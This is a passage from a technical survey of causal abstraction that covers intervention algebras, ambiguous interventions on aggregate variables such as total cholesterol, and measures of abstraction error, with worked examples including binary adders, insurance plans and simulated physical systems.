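A translation keeps all the detail of the original model, so it does not simplify the model by itself. To get a coarser model, one can translate the variables and then group the new ones as in constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this combination abstraction-under-translation, which is relative to a stated class of permitted translations, such as linear translations. For neural networks, distributed alignment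 search uses training to find a suitable rotation.

Lorenz and Tull formally define the same combination, which they call iso-constructive abstraction, and prove that it is always a strong abstraction. To check a proposed one, they take each high-level intervention, work out the matching interventional on the low-level model, solve both edited models and compare their outputs on various inputs. For the rotation and "set Q₁ to 1", the output under the intervention equals 1 AND X₂ for all four inputs.

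### Which edits behave like setting a variable

Most interventionals do not isolate anything that one would call a component of the model. Geiger and colleagues single out the ones that combine in the way hard interventions do. Hard interventions obey two rules:

- If two interventions have different targets, their order does not matter.
- If they have the same target, the second erases the first.

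A set of interventionals is an intervention algebra if we can match its members one to one with the hard interventions on some set of variables, so that applying interventionals in sequence corresponds to applying the matching hard interventions in the same order. These variables need not be those of the original model. For the rotation, they are Q₁, Q₂, the inputs and the output.

The two rules are enough to simplify any sequence of interventions by deleting each one that a later intervention on the same target overrides, then sorting the rest by target. Two sequences have the same effect exactly when they simplify to the same list. For example, "set Q₁ to 0, set Q₂ to 1, set Q₁ to 1" simplifies to "set Q₁ to 1, set Q₂ to 1".

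Geiger and colleagues prove that any set of soft interventions on single variables, together with all sequences of them, forms an intervention algebra. Replacing the mechanisms of two different variables gives the same model in either order, and a second replacement for the same variable discards the first. The corresponding hard interventions act on a new kind of variable, whose value is the function currently used as the mechanism.

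The theorem doesn't solve the problem with the soft interventions on Q₁ and Q₂. They satisfy the rules if the target is the pair of mechanisms for Y₁ and Y₂, because the second replacement then overwrites the first. But an experimenter who wants to treat Q₁ and Q₂ as separate targets needs both changes to remain in effect.

**Fixing a digit qualifies.** Here several quantities share one variable, the reverse of the rotation. Suppose X is an integer, and an interventional sets one of its decimal digits and leaves the others as the old mechanism produced them. If the old mechanism gives 472, setting the tens digit to 5 gives 452. Setting the units digit to 9 as well gives 459, whichever digit is set first. Setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 3 gives 432, the same as setting it to 3 directly. In this algebra, each digit is a variable with values from 0 to 9.

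The same idea applies in base 2 to the binary adder with one bit fixed. Fixing the sum bit X₄ to 1 sets the last binary digit of Y₃ to 1. The soft intervention Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1 has the same effect, but only if the carry bit X₃ is still computed from the inputs. If X₃ is already fixed to 0, fixing X₄ to 1 makes the circuit output 1 for every input. The digit interventional gives the same result, but the soft intervention gives 3 when both inputs are 1.

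The circuit's states correspond one to one with the high-level states, so bijective translation applies to the whole model. All 81 hard interventions on the circuit therefore have exact high-level counterparts, including the 36 that the conservative remedy excluded.

Negation does not qualify because it breaks the second rule, which requires two negations to have the same effect as one. Negating a binary variable's mechanism twice restores the original mechanism. No change of coordinates can fix this, because setting a variable to a value twice is always the same as setting it once.

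Breaking the rule also affects the order condition on ω. Geiger and colleagues define intervention i as coming before intervention j if performing i after j changes nothing. Every hard intervention comes before itself, but negation does not, so the relation is no longer a proper ordering. Saulus and colleagues, who also allow interventionals, do not require an intervention algebra. They require only that each set of interventions has some ordering and that ω preserves it.

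Adding a constant fails in the same way. Adding 3 to the mechanism of X and 5 to the mechanism of Y gives the same result in either order, so the first rule holds. But adding 3 and then 5 to the same mechanism adds 8, while the second rule requires the same result as adding 5 alone. In Eberhardt and Scheines's study design, which pays each subject an extra $10,000 a year, intervening twice raises each subject's annual income by $20,000. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a neural network's internal state, has the same form.

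There are two ways to recast an addition so that it obeys the rules. They differ if an earlier intervention has already changed the mechanism, for example by fixing everyone's income at $50,000.

| Version | Income after the earlier change | Effect of a second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Add $10,000 to whatever the mechanism gives | $60,000 | adds to the first |
| Replace the mechanism by "original income plus $10,000" | original income plus $10,000 | replaces the first |
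| Split income into base and bonus, and set the bonus to $10,000 | $60,000 | replaces the first |

The second version is a soft intervention, and it undoes the earlier change. The third version keeps that change if the change fixed only the base. This version describes the payment as a hard intervention on a new variable, so it suits a scheme with one payment whose size can vary. If payments accumulate, neither recast version describes them, and one has to give up the second rule.

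### Choosing a kind of intervention

A hard intervention is the best choice if the quantity has a group of variables to itself and we can set the whole group, whatever the group's internal coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on given groups only if it re-encodes values within each group and then, at most, reorders the variables. In the rotation example, we can treat Y₁ and Y₂ as one group and set both, but only if we are willing to set Q₁ and Q₂ together.

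A soft intervention is the better choice for studying how a variable responds to its causes, such as what happens when a doctor uses a new formula for a dose. Practical limits can also force the choice. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) notes that cutting a variable off from its causes is effective for finding the variable's direct effects, but that experimenters need interventions that preserve the causes' influence when removing it is impractical or unethical.

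Interventionals are necessary when the quantity shares its variables with other quantities that have to stay as they are, or when the edit has to respect changes that other people have already made. In either case, one should state the full set of new coordinates and check the two rules before calling the operation "setting" the quantity.

Each step up in generality makes a claim harder to test. Consider one binary variable with two binary parents, and count only those interventionals that read the variable's own mechanism:

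| Kind of intervention | How many are possible | Runs needed to confirm what one does |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 1 |
| Soft | 16 | 4, one for each setting of the parents |
| Interventional | 16¹⁶, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64, four for each of 16 old mechanisms |

If we know that an intervention is hard, we can find the value it sets from one run. To identify a soft intervention, we have to vary the values of the parents. To identify an interventional, we also have to vary the starting mechanism, because two interventionals can agree on the original model and differ after another edit. Requiring an intervention algebra reduces the work, because its two rules specify how edits combine, and testing a few sequences of edits is enough to expose a violation.

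Translating a model with any bijection gives an exact transformation, so exactness alone is no evidence that the new variables are the right ones. The testable claim is that the translated model has particular mechanisms, such as Q₁ = X₁. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat a proposed way of dividing a network into separate features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

Suppose someone believes the rotation is 30° instead of 20°. For the input (0, 1), their version of "set Q₁ to 1" moves the variables to about (1.358, 0.353). The true quantities are then 1.156 and 0.796, which add up to 1.952, so the output is 0 where the hypothesis predicts 1. The test can refute the hypothesis because the hypothesis specifies a single angle. If any bijection were allowed, the test would rule out almost nothing, since a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) implies that, under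 mild assumptions, a network implements any algorithm that solves its task.

A circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how much of the computation the interventional itself can do. The task is to compare the bits within each of two pairs and report whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. The circuit instead computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and computes D₂, the final answer, directly from all four bits. A bijective translation turns the circuit into the algorithm, with B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = [D₁ = D₂].

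To set B₁ to 1, the interventional fixes D₁ to 1 in the circuit and gives D₂ a mechanism that computes whether the second pair matches. If an earlier intervention has fixed B₂, D₂ must become a constant instead, so the edit depends on the mechanisms already in place. Fixing D₁ alone changes no other variable in the circuit, including the answer. B₁ affects the answer in the translated model only because the interventional also changes D₂'s mechanism.

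Geiger, Harding and Icard still count the circuit as an implementation of the algorithm, because the translation gives full control over B₁ and B₂. They accept that the algorithm may be a poor explanation of how the circuit works, particularly for someone who wants to predict the circuit's behaviour on new kinds of input.

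## Intervening on a high-level variable that can be set in many ways

In the rotation example, "set Q₁ to 1" had a definite meaning because the model also contained Q₂, which the intervention held fixed. A model that contains total cholesterol but neither LDL nor HDL has no second coordinate to hold fixed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person's risk score rises by 3 points for every 10 units of LDL and falls by 4 points for every 10 units of HDL. Each row below raises the total by 10:

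| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +3 |
| 0 | +10 | −4 |
| +5 | +5 | −0.5 |
| +30 | −20 | +17 |

The effect can have either sign, and it has no upper or lower limit if LDL and HDL may move in opposite directions.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such an intervention ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is Medium when exactly one of them is high:

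| LDL | HDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| low | high | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| high | low | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | High | 8% | 30% |

The risk in the whole population is about 48%. Setting everyone's total to Medium could lower it to 10% or raise it to 80%.

When asked for the effect of setting total cholesterol to Medium, we could give the whole range of possible effects, average over them using prior probabilities, or say "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines consider all three answers defensible, but they object to giving one value without mentioning the others, which is what happens in a randomised trial. In a trial of a drug that raises only HDL, researchers would find a risk of 10%, but they couldn't tell from the data that another drug could produce the same total and a risk of 80%.

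Whether an effect is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 30% for both kinds of Medium total, so that effect is no longer ambiguous. But HDL also causes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. The effect of a Medium total on that disease is still ambiguous, because the risk is either 90% or 20% depending on the HDL level.

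### The abstract invariance condition

An intervention on a high-level variable is unambiguous if low-level states with the same high-level value also have the same effects downstream. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition. With F again standing for one update of every low-level variable, the condition is:

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(F(v₁, u)) = τ(F(v₂, u)) in every context u.

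Massidda and colleagues' formula for high-level mechanisms requires the same thing, so the condition has the same timing problem and fails for the merged chain.

If we know the low-level model, we can check the condition by listing the values that τ merges and comparing the downstream mechanisms' outputs for those values in each context. In a linear model, we only need to compare ratios. Suppose the total is the sum of αⱼAⱼ over the components Aⱼ, and each component contributes βⱼAⱼ to the outcome. The condition holds exactly when βⱼ/αⱼ is the same for every component. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) call this proportional aggregation in *Lost in Aggregation*. This is a strong assumption. For years of education to satisfy it as a cause of wages, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise wages as much as an extra year of high school.

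*Neural Causal Abstractions* gives an example that summarises a dish by its calories, calculated as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein, in grams. Fifty grams of carbohydrate and fifty grams of protein both come to 200 calories, so the calorie count is safe for predicting body mass index only if the two affect the index equally.

Without the low-level model, the condition is easier to refute than to confirm. An experiment refutes it if two merged values have different average effects. Equal averages do not confirm it, because the condition must hold in each context. Suppose Y equals X in half of all contexts and 1 − X in the other half. Y then equals 1 half the time whether X is set to 0 or to 1, yet changing X changes Y in every context. If the two values of X were merged, we could still predict averages, but we could not say what would have happened to a particular person.

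Economists and epidemiologists often have no experiment and rely on an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, one well-known study used quarter of birth as an instrument for the effect of education on wages. Under proportional aggregation, two valid instruments should give the same estimate, and the Sargan test checks whether they do. In simulations with 1,000 observations per dataset, Tsao and colleagues found that the test worked as expected with two strong instruments, but had very little power at a false-positive rate of 1% if even one instrument was weak. Passing the test is also weak evidence of proportional aggregation, because two instruments that change the components in the same proportions give equal estimates whatever effects the components have on the outcome.

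### Reading the intervention as a draw

When the condition fails, Xia and Bareinboim keep the coarse variable but redefine what setting that variable means. Their example has two insurance companies of equal size and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but 10% under plan 2. A data scientist who records only whether a plan is cheap merges plans 1 and 2, so "give the customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous.

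They treat this intervention as a random draw from the cheap plans. In general, a hard intervention that sets a high-level variable to h becomes a soft intervention on the group of low-level variables behind it. The soft intervention draws the value c with probability

σ(c) = P(c | τ(c) = h, pa),

where pa stands for the values of the variable's parents. If a hidden common cause influences the group, σ depends on that as well.

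At company 1, 80% of customers with a cheap plan have plan 1, so the success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, only 20% of them have plan 1, and the rate is 0.26. The average over both companies is 0.5. (The printed calculation gives 0.596 because it weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3, although the model makes them equally likely.)

The equation assumes that whoever intervenes chooses among the cheap plans as each company already does. Neither model implies this. A regulator who required every cheap plan to be plan 1 would also be giving customers cheap plans, and 90% of claims would succeed.

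Given σ, Xia and Bareinboim construct the high-level model in three steps:

1. Split each low-level variable into a part that τ keeps and a part that it discards.
2. Treat the discarded part as exogenous, and draw it according to σ.
3. Let each high-level mechanism rebuild the low-level values from both parts, apply the low-level mechanism and then apply τ.

They call the result a projected abstraction and prove that it agrees with the low-level model on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about the high-level variables, as long as we interpret high-level interventions through σ.

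The high-level graph may need extra arrows. In the low-level model, the company affects claims only through the plan. Once we set the plan to "cheap", the success rate still depends on the company, because the company affects which cheap plan the customer gets. The high-level graph therefore needs an arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for a variable X that breaks the invariance condition, where a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause:

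| Pattern around X | Arrows to add | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X → Y | Z → Y | Z affects which version of X occurs |
| Z ↔ X → Y | Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y | The hidden cause affects which version of X occurs |
| Z ← X → Y | Z ↔ Y | Z and Y respond to the same version of X |

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) illustrates the last rule with an example. X is a random whole number from 1 to 100, two other variables copy it, and the coarse model keeps only whether X is at most 40. If X is at most 40, each copy has a 1 in 40 chance of being 10. But if we learn that one copy is 10, the other must be 10 too, and the coarse variable does not account for this.

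### What the data can then determine

In practice, nobody has the full low-level model, so we have to estimate the high-level effect from data. Xia and Bareinboim prove that we can answer a high-level question across the abstraction exactly when standard methods can answer it from the high-level data and the graph with the added arrows. In the insurance example, we can take the success rate of cheap plans at each company and average the rates, weighted by company size, without knowing which cheap plan each person had.

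The added arrows can also make a question unanswerable. Suppose a hidden cause affects both X and Z, and X affects Y. Before merging, we can read the effect of X on Y directly from how Y varies with X. If merging values of X breaks the invariance condition, the second rule adds a hidden common cause of X and Y, and observational data no longer determine the effect in general. In a later paper with Paul Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim list this as a drawback of their approach, along with the extra assumptions needed to choose σ.

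They tested the added arrows on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture depends on a digit from 0 to 9, and a colour label depends on the picture. The high-level model keeps only whether the picture is light or dark. They trained three neural models to estimate the effect of shade on the label for a given digit:

- A model with the original graph could not learn the effect.
- A model with the added arrows made smaller errors as the sample grew.
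- A model trained on the full pictures also improved with more data, but its errors were larger because it had to work in many more dimensions.

A second experiment tested how small a representation can be. Digit and colour share a hidden cause, so that 0s are red and 5s are cyan, for example. A good model should generate red 0s when sampling observed 0s, and 0s of every colour when someone sets the digit to 0. It should also generate cyan 0s for the counterfactual in which pictures of 5s had their digit set to 0. An earlier method that has to satisfy the invariance condition passed all three tests with a 16-dimensional representation but failed with a single bit. The projected method passed with one bit, because a generator trained to sample from σ fills in the detail that the bit does not store. Xia and Bareinboim present this comparison as sample images, so it is less precise than the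 error curves from the first experiment.

### Confounding that appears when variables are aggregated

In the insurance example, half the customers at each company have a cheap plan. Suppose instead that 80% of customers at company 1 and 20% at company 2 have a cheap plan, and that each company keeps its mix of plans 1 and 2. Most people with a cheap plan are now at company 1, so the observed success rate for cheap plans is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. Giving everyone a cheap plan according to σ still gives a success rate of 0.5.

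The difference is due to confounding, because the company affects both whether a plan is cheap and how good the cheap plans are. This confounding appears only when we merge plans 1 and 2, since the low-level model has no confounding between plan and claim.

Another choice of distribution removes the gap between the interventional and observed success rates. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, define the natural micro-realisation as a draw from P(X | τ(X) = h), which does not depend on the parents. Across both companies, 68% of cheap plans are plan 1, so the success rate under this intervention is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.644, the same as the observed rate. They prove that the two rates always match when X affects Y without confounding at the low level. One can then read the high-level effect from the data without knowing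 the low-level mechanisms.

The intervention "give everyone a cheap plan" has an effect of 0.5 if each company keeps its own mix and 0.644 if everyone draws from the pooled mix. A lemma from Zhu and colleagues implies that the two draws have the same effect at each company exactly when company and claim are independent given whether the plan is cheap, which can be checked with high-level data alone.

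Zhu and colleagues also describe two identical shops that sell the same two products. Let the prices be $10 and $2, and let the sales of the two products vary independently and by equal amounts. Both owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold:

| | How the owner sets total sales | Revenue per extra item | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | Draws sales of both products from their usual distribution for that total | $6 | No confounding, since past data also show $6 |
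| Shop B | Leaves the $10 product alone and advertises the $2 product until the total is right | $2 | Confounding, since past data show $6 |

The shops have the same past data and low-level model, so whether total sales and revenue are confounded depends entirely on how the owner intends to change the total.

Aggregation can also conceal confounding. In another of their examples, everyone who buys an item on promotion also buys one at full price, so promotions raise both full-price sales and revenue. If full prices differ enough between products, the owner can choose a mix of products for which setting total full-price sales has exactly the effect on revenue predicted from past totals, but no such mix exists if all full prices are equal.

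Drawing sales figures at random for thousands of products would be expensive. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a constant to each product's existing sales instead, which can have the same average effect. In the shops above, selling five more of each product adds 10 items and $60 of revenue, or $6 per item.

### How far the observed mix can be trusted

The natural micro-realisation depends on the population. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, it gives a risk of about 61% for a Medium total, above the overall risk of 48%. Suppose that high LDL and high HDL swap frequencies, so that 20% of people have high LDL and 40% have high HDL. The risk for a Medium total becomes 29%, below the new overall risk of 34%. LDL and HDL have the same effects in both populations, but setting the total to Medium raises the risk in the first and lowers it in the second.

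Zhu and colleagues accept this dependence on context. They note that it is largely absent for gases at equilibrium, because the microscopic states consistent with a given volume or pressure have the same distribution whether someone observed that value or set it.

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, apply the natural micro-realisation to events such as "the temperature is above 100 degrees". Setting the temperature to 99.9 degrees would prevent this event but could leave everything downstream almost unchanged. They instead draw the temperature from its observed distribution in cases where the event does not occur. For a single cause and effect without confounding, the resulting two-event model matches the detailed one exactly.

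If an intervention sets several events, Haghighat and Janzing draw each variable independently, which can lose information. In one of their examples, X lowers Y, and both raise Z. Large values of Y therefore usually come with low values of X, but separate draws for "Y is large" and "X is normal" ignore this. The match is no longer exact, which they accept because they want simple explanations of rare events.

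Tsao and colleagues raise two objections to relying on the observed distribution. First, it may contain no cases with the value we want to set, and causal studies are often done to predict the effects of new values. Second, we might merely select cases in which the total already has the right value. Selection leaves hidden common causes in place, so components with no effect could appear to have one. Zhu and colleagues avoid the second problem by drawing values and then imposing them on the system.

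Xia and Bareinboim's σ fares worse by this standard, because Tsao and colleagues require an intervention to cut the components off from their usual causes, and σ is designed to let the parents influence the draw. This does little harm when the parents are recorded, as the companies are, since one can report the effect for each company. It is harder to defend when σ depends on a hidden cause. Tsao and colleagues allow that some interventions may reasonably leave such influences in place, but they warn that confounding can then be mistaken for a causal effect.

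Beckers doubts that any general rule will determine the effect of intervening on such a variable. On this view, a hard intervention on a coarse variable is a disjunctive intervention on the detailed ones, such as "set LDL high and HDL low, or set HDL high and LDL low". Defining its effect precisely requires one distribution over low-level values for observations and another for interventions. Beckers cites Judea Pearl's conclusion, from work on disjunctive interventions within a single model, that any precise answer depends on ad hoc, metaphysical assumptions. Beckers expects the problem to be considerably harder with two models and leaves it for future work. The insurance example supports this doubt, since 0.5, 0.644 and 0.9 are each correct for some way of handing out cheap plans.

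### Merging only what is known to be equivalent

One can avoid choosing a distribution by using a representation that satisfies the invariance condition. Without knowledge of the mechanisms, the only representation guaranteed to satisfy it is one that keeps every low-level value distinct, which does not reduce the number of values. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, illustrate this with a picture of an animal and a rotated copy. One can merge the two pictures if the label depends on whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but not if it depends on whether the animal is lying on its side.

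Their solution uses known invariances, which are changes to a group's values that never affect the output of any downstream mechanism. They link two values whenever such a change turns one into the other, then merge all values that a chain of links connects. If three districts vote for candidate A or B and only the number of votes matters, reordering the votes is an invariance. The eight possible results then merge into four, one for each number of votes for A. Under majority vote, these four could merge into two, because the outcome depends only on whether A has at least two votes, but reordering alone can't link results with different numbers of votes for A.

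For pictures, Kroeger and colleagues learn the representation with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give an input and its altered versions similar representations. The method needs no distribution over micro-realisations, and it keeps all the answers that can be lost by adding the extra arrows. But someone must know the invariances in advance, and if one is wrong, the ambiguity returns. The method also doesn't help with total cholesterol, because exchanging LDL for HDL changes the risk, so it would keep the two separate.

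### Reporting the mix together with the effect

Tsao and colleagues emphasise that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution over its components, even if nobody states it. Anyone making such a claim should therefore state the distribution. In a linear model, let αⱼ be the weight of component j in the total, βⱼ its effect on the outcome, and dⱼ its average change when the total rises by one unit. The effect of the total is then the sum of βⱼdⱼ, where the αⱼdⱼ must sum to 1.

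They use this formula to show what a study with an instrument measures. In their simulation, the total is the sum of two components, which raise the outcome by 1 and 2 per unit, and the instrument moves both equally. The study therefore estimates an effect of 1.5. The actual effect of raising the total by one unit is 2 − d₁:

| Share of the increase through the first component (d₁) | Actual effect | Estimate from the instrument |
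|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 4 | 1.5 |

If the high-level variable has two components with different effects, the estimate is correct only for a policy that changes them in the same proportions as the instrument does. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not make it apply to other policies.

For cholesterol, a complete statement would be that a Medium total leads to a 61% risk of heart disease if LDL and HDL occur in the proportions now found among people with that total, and that other mixes give risks from 10% to 80%. A reader considering a different drug can then see that the 61% may not apply. If the distribution of components depends on something else, as it does on the insurance company, the report should give the effect for each case. When the components are unknown, the range may be unknown too, and one can say only which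 drug or policy produced the result. A trial can often report more, at little cost, by measuring its patients' LDL and HDL as well as their total.

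## Measuring the error of an abstraction and learning one from data

Few useful high-level models satisfy the consistency equation exactly. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong for every real gas, but engineers use it because they know roughly how large the error is. Comparing imperfect models, or training a computer to find a good one, requires a numerical measure of how far each model is from satisfying the equation.

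### A distance, a distribution and a statistic

Geiger and colleagues build this number from three ingredients: a distance d between high-level states, a probability distribution P over low-level interventions, and a statistic S, such as the mean or the maximum, which reduces many distances to one figure. With i drawn from P,

error = S[ d( τ(Solve(L under i)), Solve(H under ω(i)) ) ].

The two arguments of d are the outcomes of the two routes through the diagram. H approximates L to within η if the error is at most η. Geiger and colleagues write that the error should be above η, which suits a similarity score rather than a distance. P may cover soft interventions and interventionals as well as hard interventions.

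In their example, a low-level model adds two whole numbers and a high-level model adds only multiples of ten. The state map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 27 and 15, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds to 40, but the high-level model adds 20 and 10 and gives 30. For 21 and 15, the rounded low-level sum and the high-level sum are both 30. The high-level model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, because it loses the carried ten. A last digit of k produces a carry with k of the ten digits it can be paired with, so 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce a carry. If all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

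The measured error depends on the statistic, since the largest error is 10 and the median is 0. It also depends on the distribution of inputs. If both numbers are prices that end in 9, every sum is off by 10, but no sum is off if one number is always a multiple of ten. The state map matters too, since rounding to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up, leaves only 25 pairs that disagree and lowers the mean error to 2.5.

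Reasonable statistics can also rank the same two translations differently. In the binary adder, no hard intervention on the sum reproduces a fault that fixes one output bit. The closest substitutes have these errors over the four inputs:

| Fault in the circuit | Closest hard intervention | Wrong outputs | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X₄ to 1 | set Y₃ to 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
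| Fix X₃ to 1 | set Y₃ to 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two substitutes have the same mean error, but the first is wrong less often and the second has a smaller maximum error. The soft interventions calculated earlier, such as Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1 for the first fault, reduce every entry to 0.

Researchers disagree about who should choose the distance. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice to the user, because one researcher may care about errors in predicted height and another may not. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that this forces a modeller to decide how important the high-level variables are just after inventing them. They argue that someone who knows the task well enough to judge this could skip the comparison and test the model on the task.

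They use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, which doesn't require this decision. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two models produces an outcome, and an observer sees only the outcome. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about which model produced it, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. The distance runs from 0, when the models are indistinguishable, to 1, when every outcome reveals which model produced it. Its drawback is that it ignores the size of an error. In a deterministic model, an error of 10 and an error of 10,000 both have distance 1.

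A high-level model whose only variable has a single possible value has zero error under any choice of distance, but it predicts nothing. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) discusses a one-variable model of this kind, which has a lower error than more informative candidates. A search for good abstractions therefore has to measure how much information the state map discards, or fix in advance which variables the high-level model must keep.

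### What the worst case and the average hide

For deterministic models, Beckers and colleagues define the error as the largest distance over all allowed interventions and contexts, using the map between contexts that minimizes it. If the error is α, no prediction is off by more than α, and an error of 0 means that H is a τ-abstraction. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also uses the worst case, measured by the Jensen-Shannon distance.

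A worst-case error does not show how common the worst case is. The rounding model would have an error of 10 even if carries were one in a million. Bizarre micro-realisations, such as a room that is half frozen and half burning, can determine the worst-case error. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use an abstraction in order to ignore such cases, and that a heater with a fan makes them very unlikely.

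They therefore offer several compromises for probabilistic models. One averages the error over contexts but takes the maximum over interventions. Another also averages over micro-realisations, weighted by how likely each is to bring about the high-level intervention, and takes the maximum only over high-level interventions. A third is the probability that the error reaches a threshold β, which is 45% for the rounding model with β = 10.

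Average errors have the opposite weakness, because a severe but rare failure barely changes them. They also don't measure error on interventions to which P gives zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) averages over environments as well as interventions. Even an average error of 0 guarantees agreement only on a set of interventions with probability one.

The measured error also depends on whether we average before or after comparing. In Spirtes and Scheines's cholesterol example, people with a Medium total have a risk of 80% if their LDL is high and 10% if their HDL is high, and the average over the observed mix is 61%. Suppose a high-level model predicts 61%. If we compare first, the prediction is off by 19 percentage points for the high-LDL group and 51 for the high-HDL group, which averages to 28 over the observed mix. If we average the two groups' risks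 first and then compare, the error is 0.

Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome of each low-level intervention with the high-level prediction before averaging. Rischel and Weichwald instead draw a low-level intervention at random, compute the overall distribution of outcomes, and compare that distribution with the prediction. They expect the error to be large when a high-level intervention has very different implementations, but under their definition it need not be. A modeller who wants the error to reveal this ambiguity should compare before averaging.

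### How errors add up along a chain

Modellers often simplify in stages, and they would like the errors of the stages to limit the error of the whole. Rischel and Weichwald show that a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not allow this. Their example has two air conditioners with settings from 1 to 100 and a temperature from 1 to 100. The first simplification ignores one air conditioner, and the second ignores both. With both set to 100, the models give these probabilities of a temperature above 1:

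| Model | Probability of a temperature above 1 | Divergence from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Both air conditioners | 39% | – |
| Ignores the second | 17% | 0.22 |
| Ignores both | 1.2% | 0.39 |

(Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% in place of 1.2%, but their formulas give 1.2%.) The divergences of the two steps add up to 0.61, yet the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52. Rischel and Weichwald prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, however small the divergences of the individual steps. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the total error is at most the sum of the steps' errors. In this example, the steps measure 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole measures 0.37.

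A modeller who knows from experiments how far a detailed model is from reality can therefore bound the error of a simplified version by comparing the two models, without repeating the experiments.

Numerical distances need more care, because a state map can stretch them. A third model in the rounding example, one that adds only hundreds, shows this. For 55 and 45, the true sum is 100 and the model with tens gives 90, an error of 10. The model with hundreds rounds both numbers down to 0 and gives 0, which agrees with the model with tens because 90 also rounds down to 0. The two errors add up to 10, but the last model is off from the true sum by 100, because rounding to hundreds leaves 100 unchanged and turns 90 into 0. Beckers and colleagues account for this by multiplying the first error by the largest factor by which τ stretches the relevant distances, which is 10 here. The Jensen-Shannon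 distance needs no such factor, because no state map can increase it.

### Testing the measures on systems with known answers

With so many possible measures, it would help to know which ones can tell a correct abstraction from an incorrect one. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty on ten simulated systems for which the right high-level model is known:

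| Area | Detailed simulation | Correct high-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | particles of a gas | ideal gas law or van der Waals equation |
| Physics | diffusing particles; a vibrating lattice | heat equation in one and two dimensions |
| Physics | spins on a lattice of atoms | Ising model of magnetism |
| Biology | individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra equations |
| Biology | genes in six cells of a fly embryo | a rule linking one signal to its neighbours' response |
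| Computing | wires, transistors and a complete 6502 processor | arithmetic, logic gates and instructions |
| Computing | a small transformer compiled from a program | the program, which ranks the items in a list |

For each system they also built incorrect versions, for example by reversing a rule, adding noise or raising the density of the gas until the ideal gas law fails. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and required a good measure to give at most 0.10 to a correct abstraction and at least 0.15 to an incorrect one.

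Their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average distance between the two routes over random interventions, each of which may set several variables at once. CAE also includes what they call a faithfulness test, which disturbs low-level variables that the high-level model leaves out. If those variables are irrelevant, disturbing them should change nothing.

Measures based on causal abstraction best separated correct from incorrect models. Measures that compare only outputs did poorly, as did those that compare sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states. Some of these could not be computed for most systems. Others, including Sobol indices (which divide an output's variance among the inputs) and scores based on the information bottleneck, gave high errors to correct abstractions. Méloux and colleagues warn that they had too few samples to judge the Sobol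 indices fairly.

Six further experiments isolate errors that ordinary runs conceal. In one, the true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The incorrect model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 for every input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Fixing m to 6 does, because z is then 9 in the system and 7 in the model. The table compares CAE, a version without the faithfulness test, and interchange intervention accuracy, a measure common in neural network research:

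| Error in the high-level model | CAE | CAE without the faithfulness test | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a resource that changes prey numbers | detected | missed | missed |
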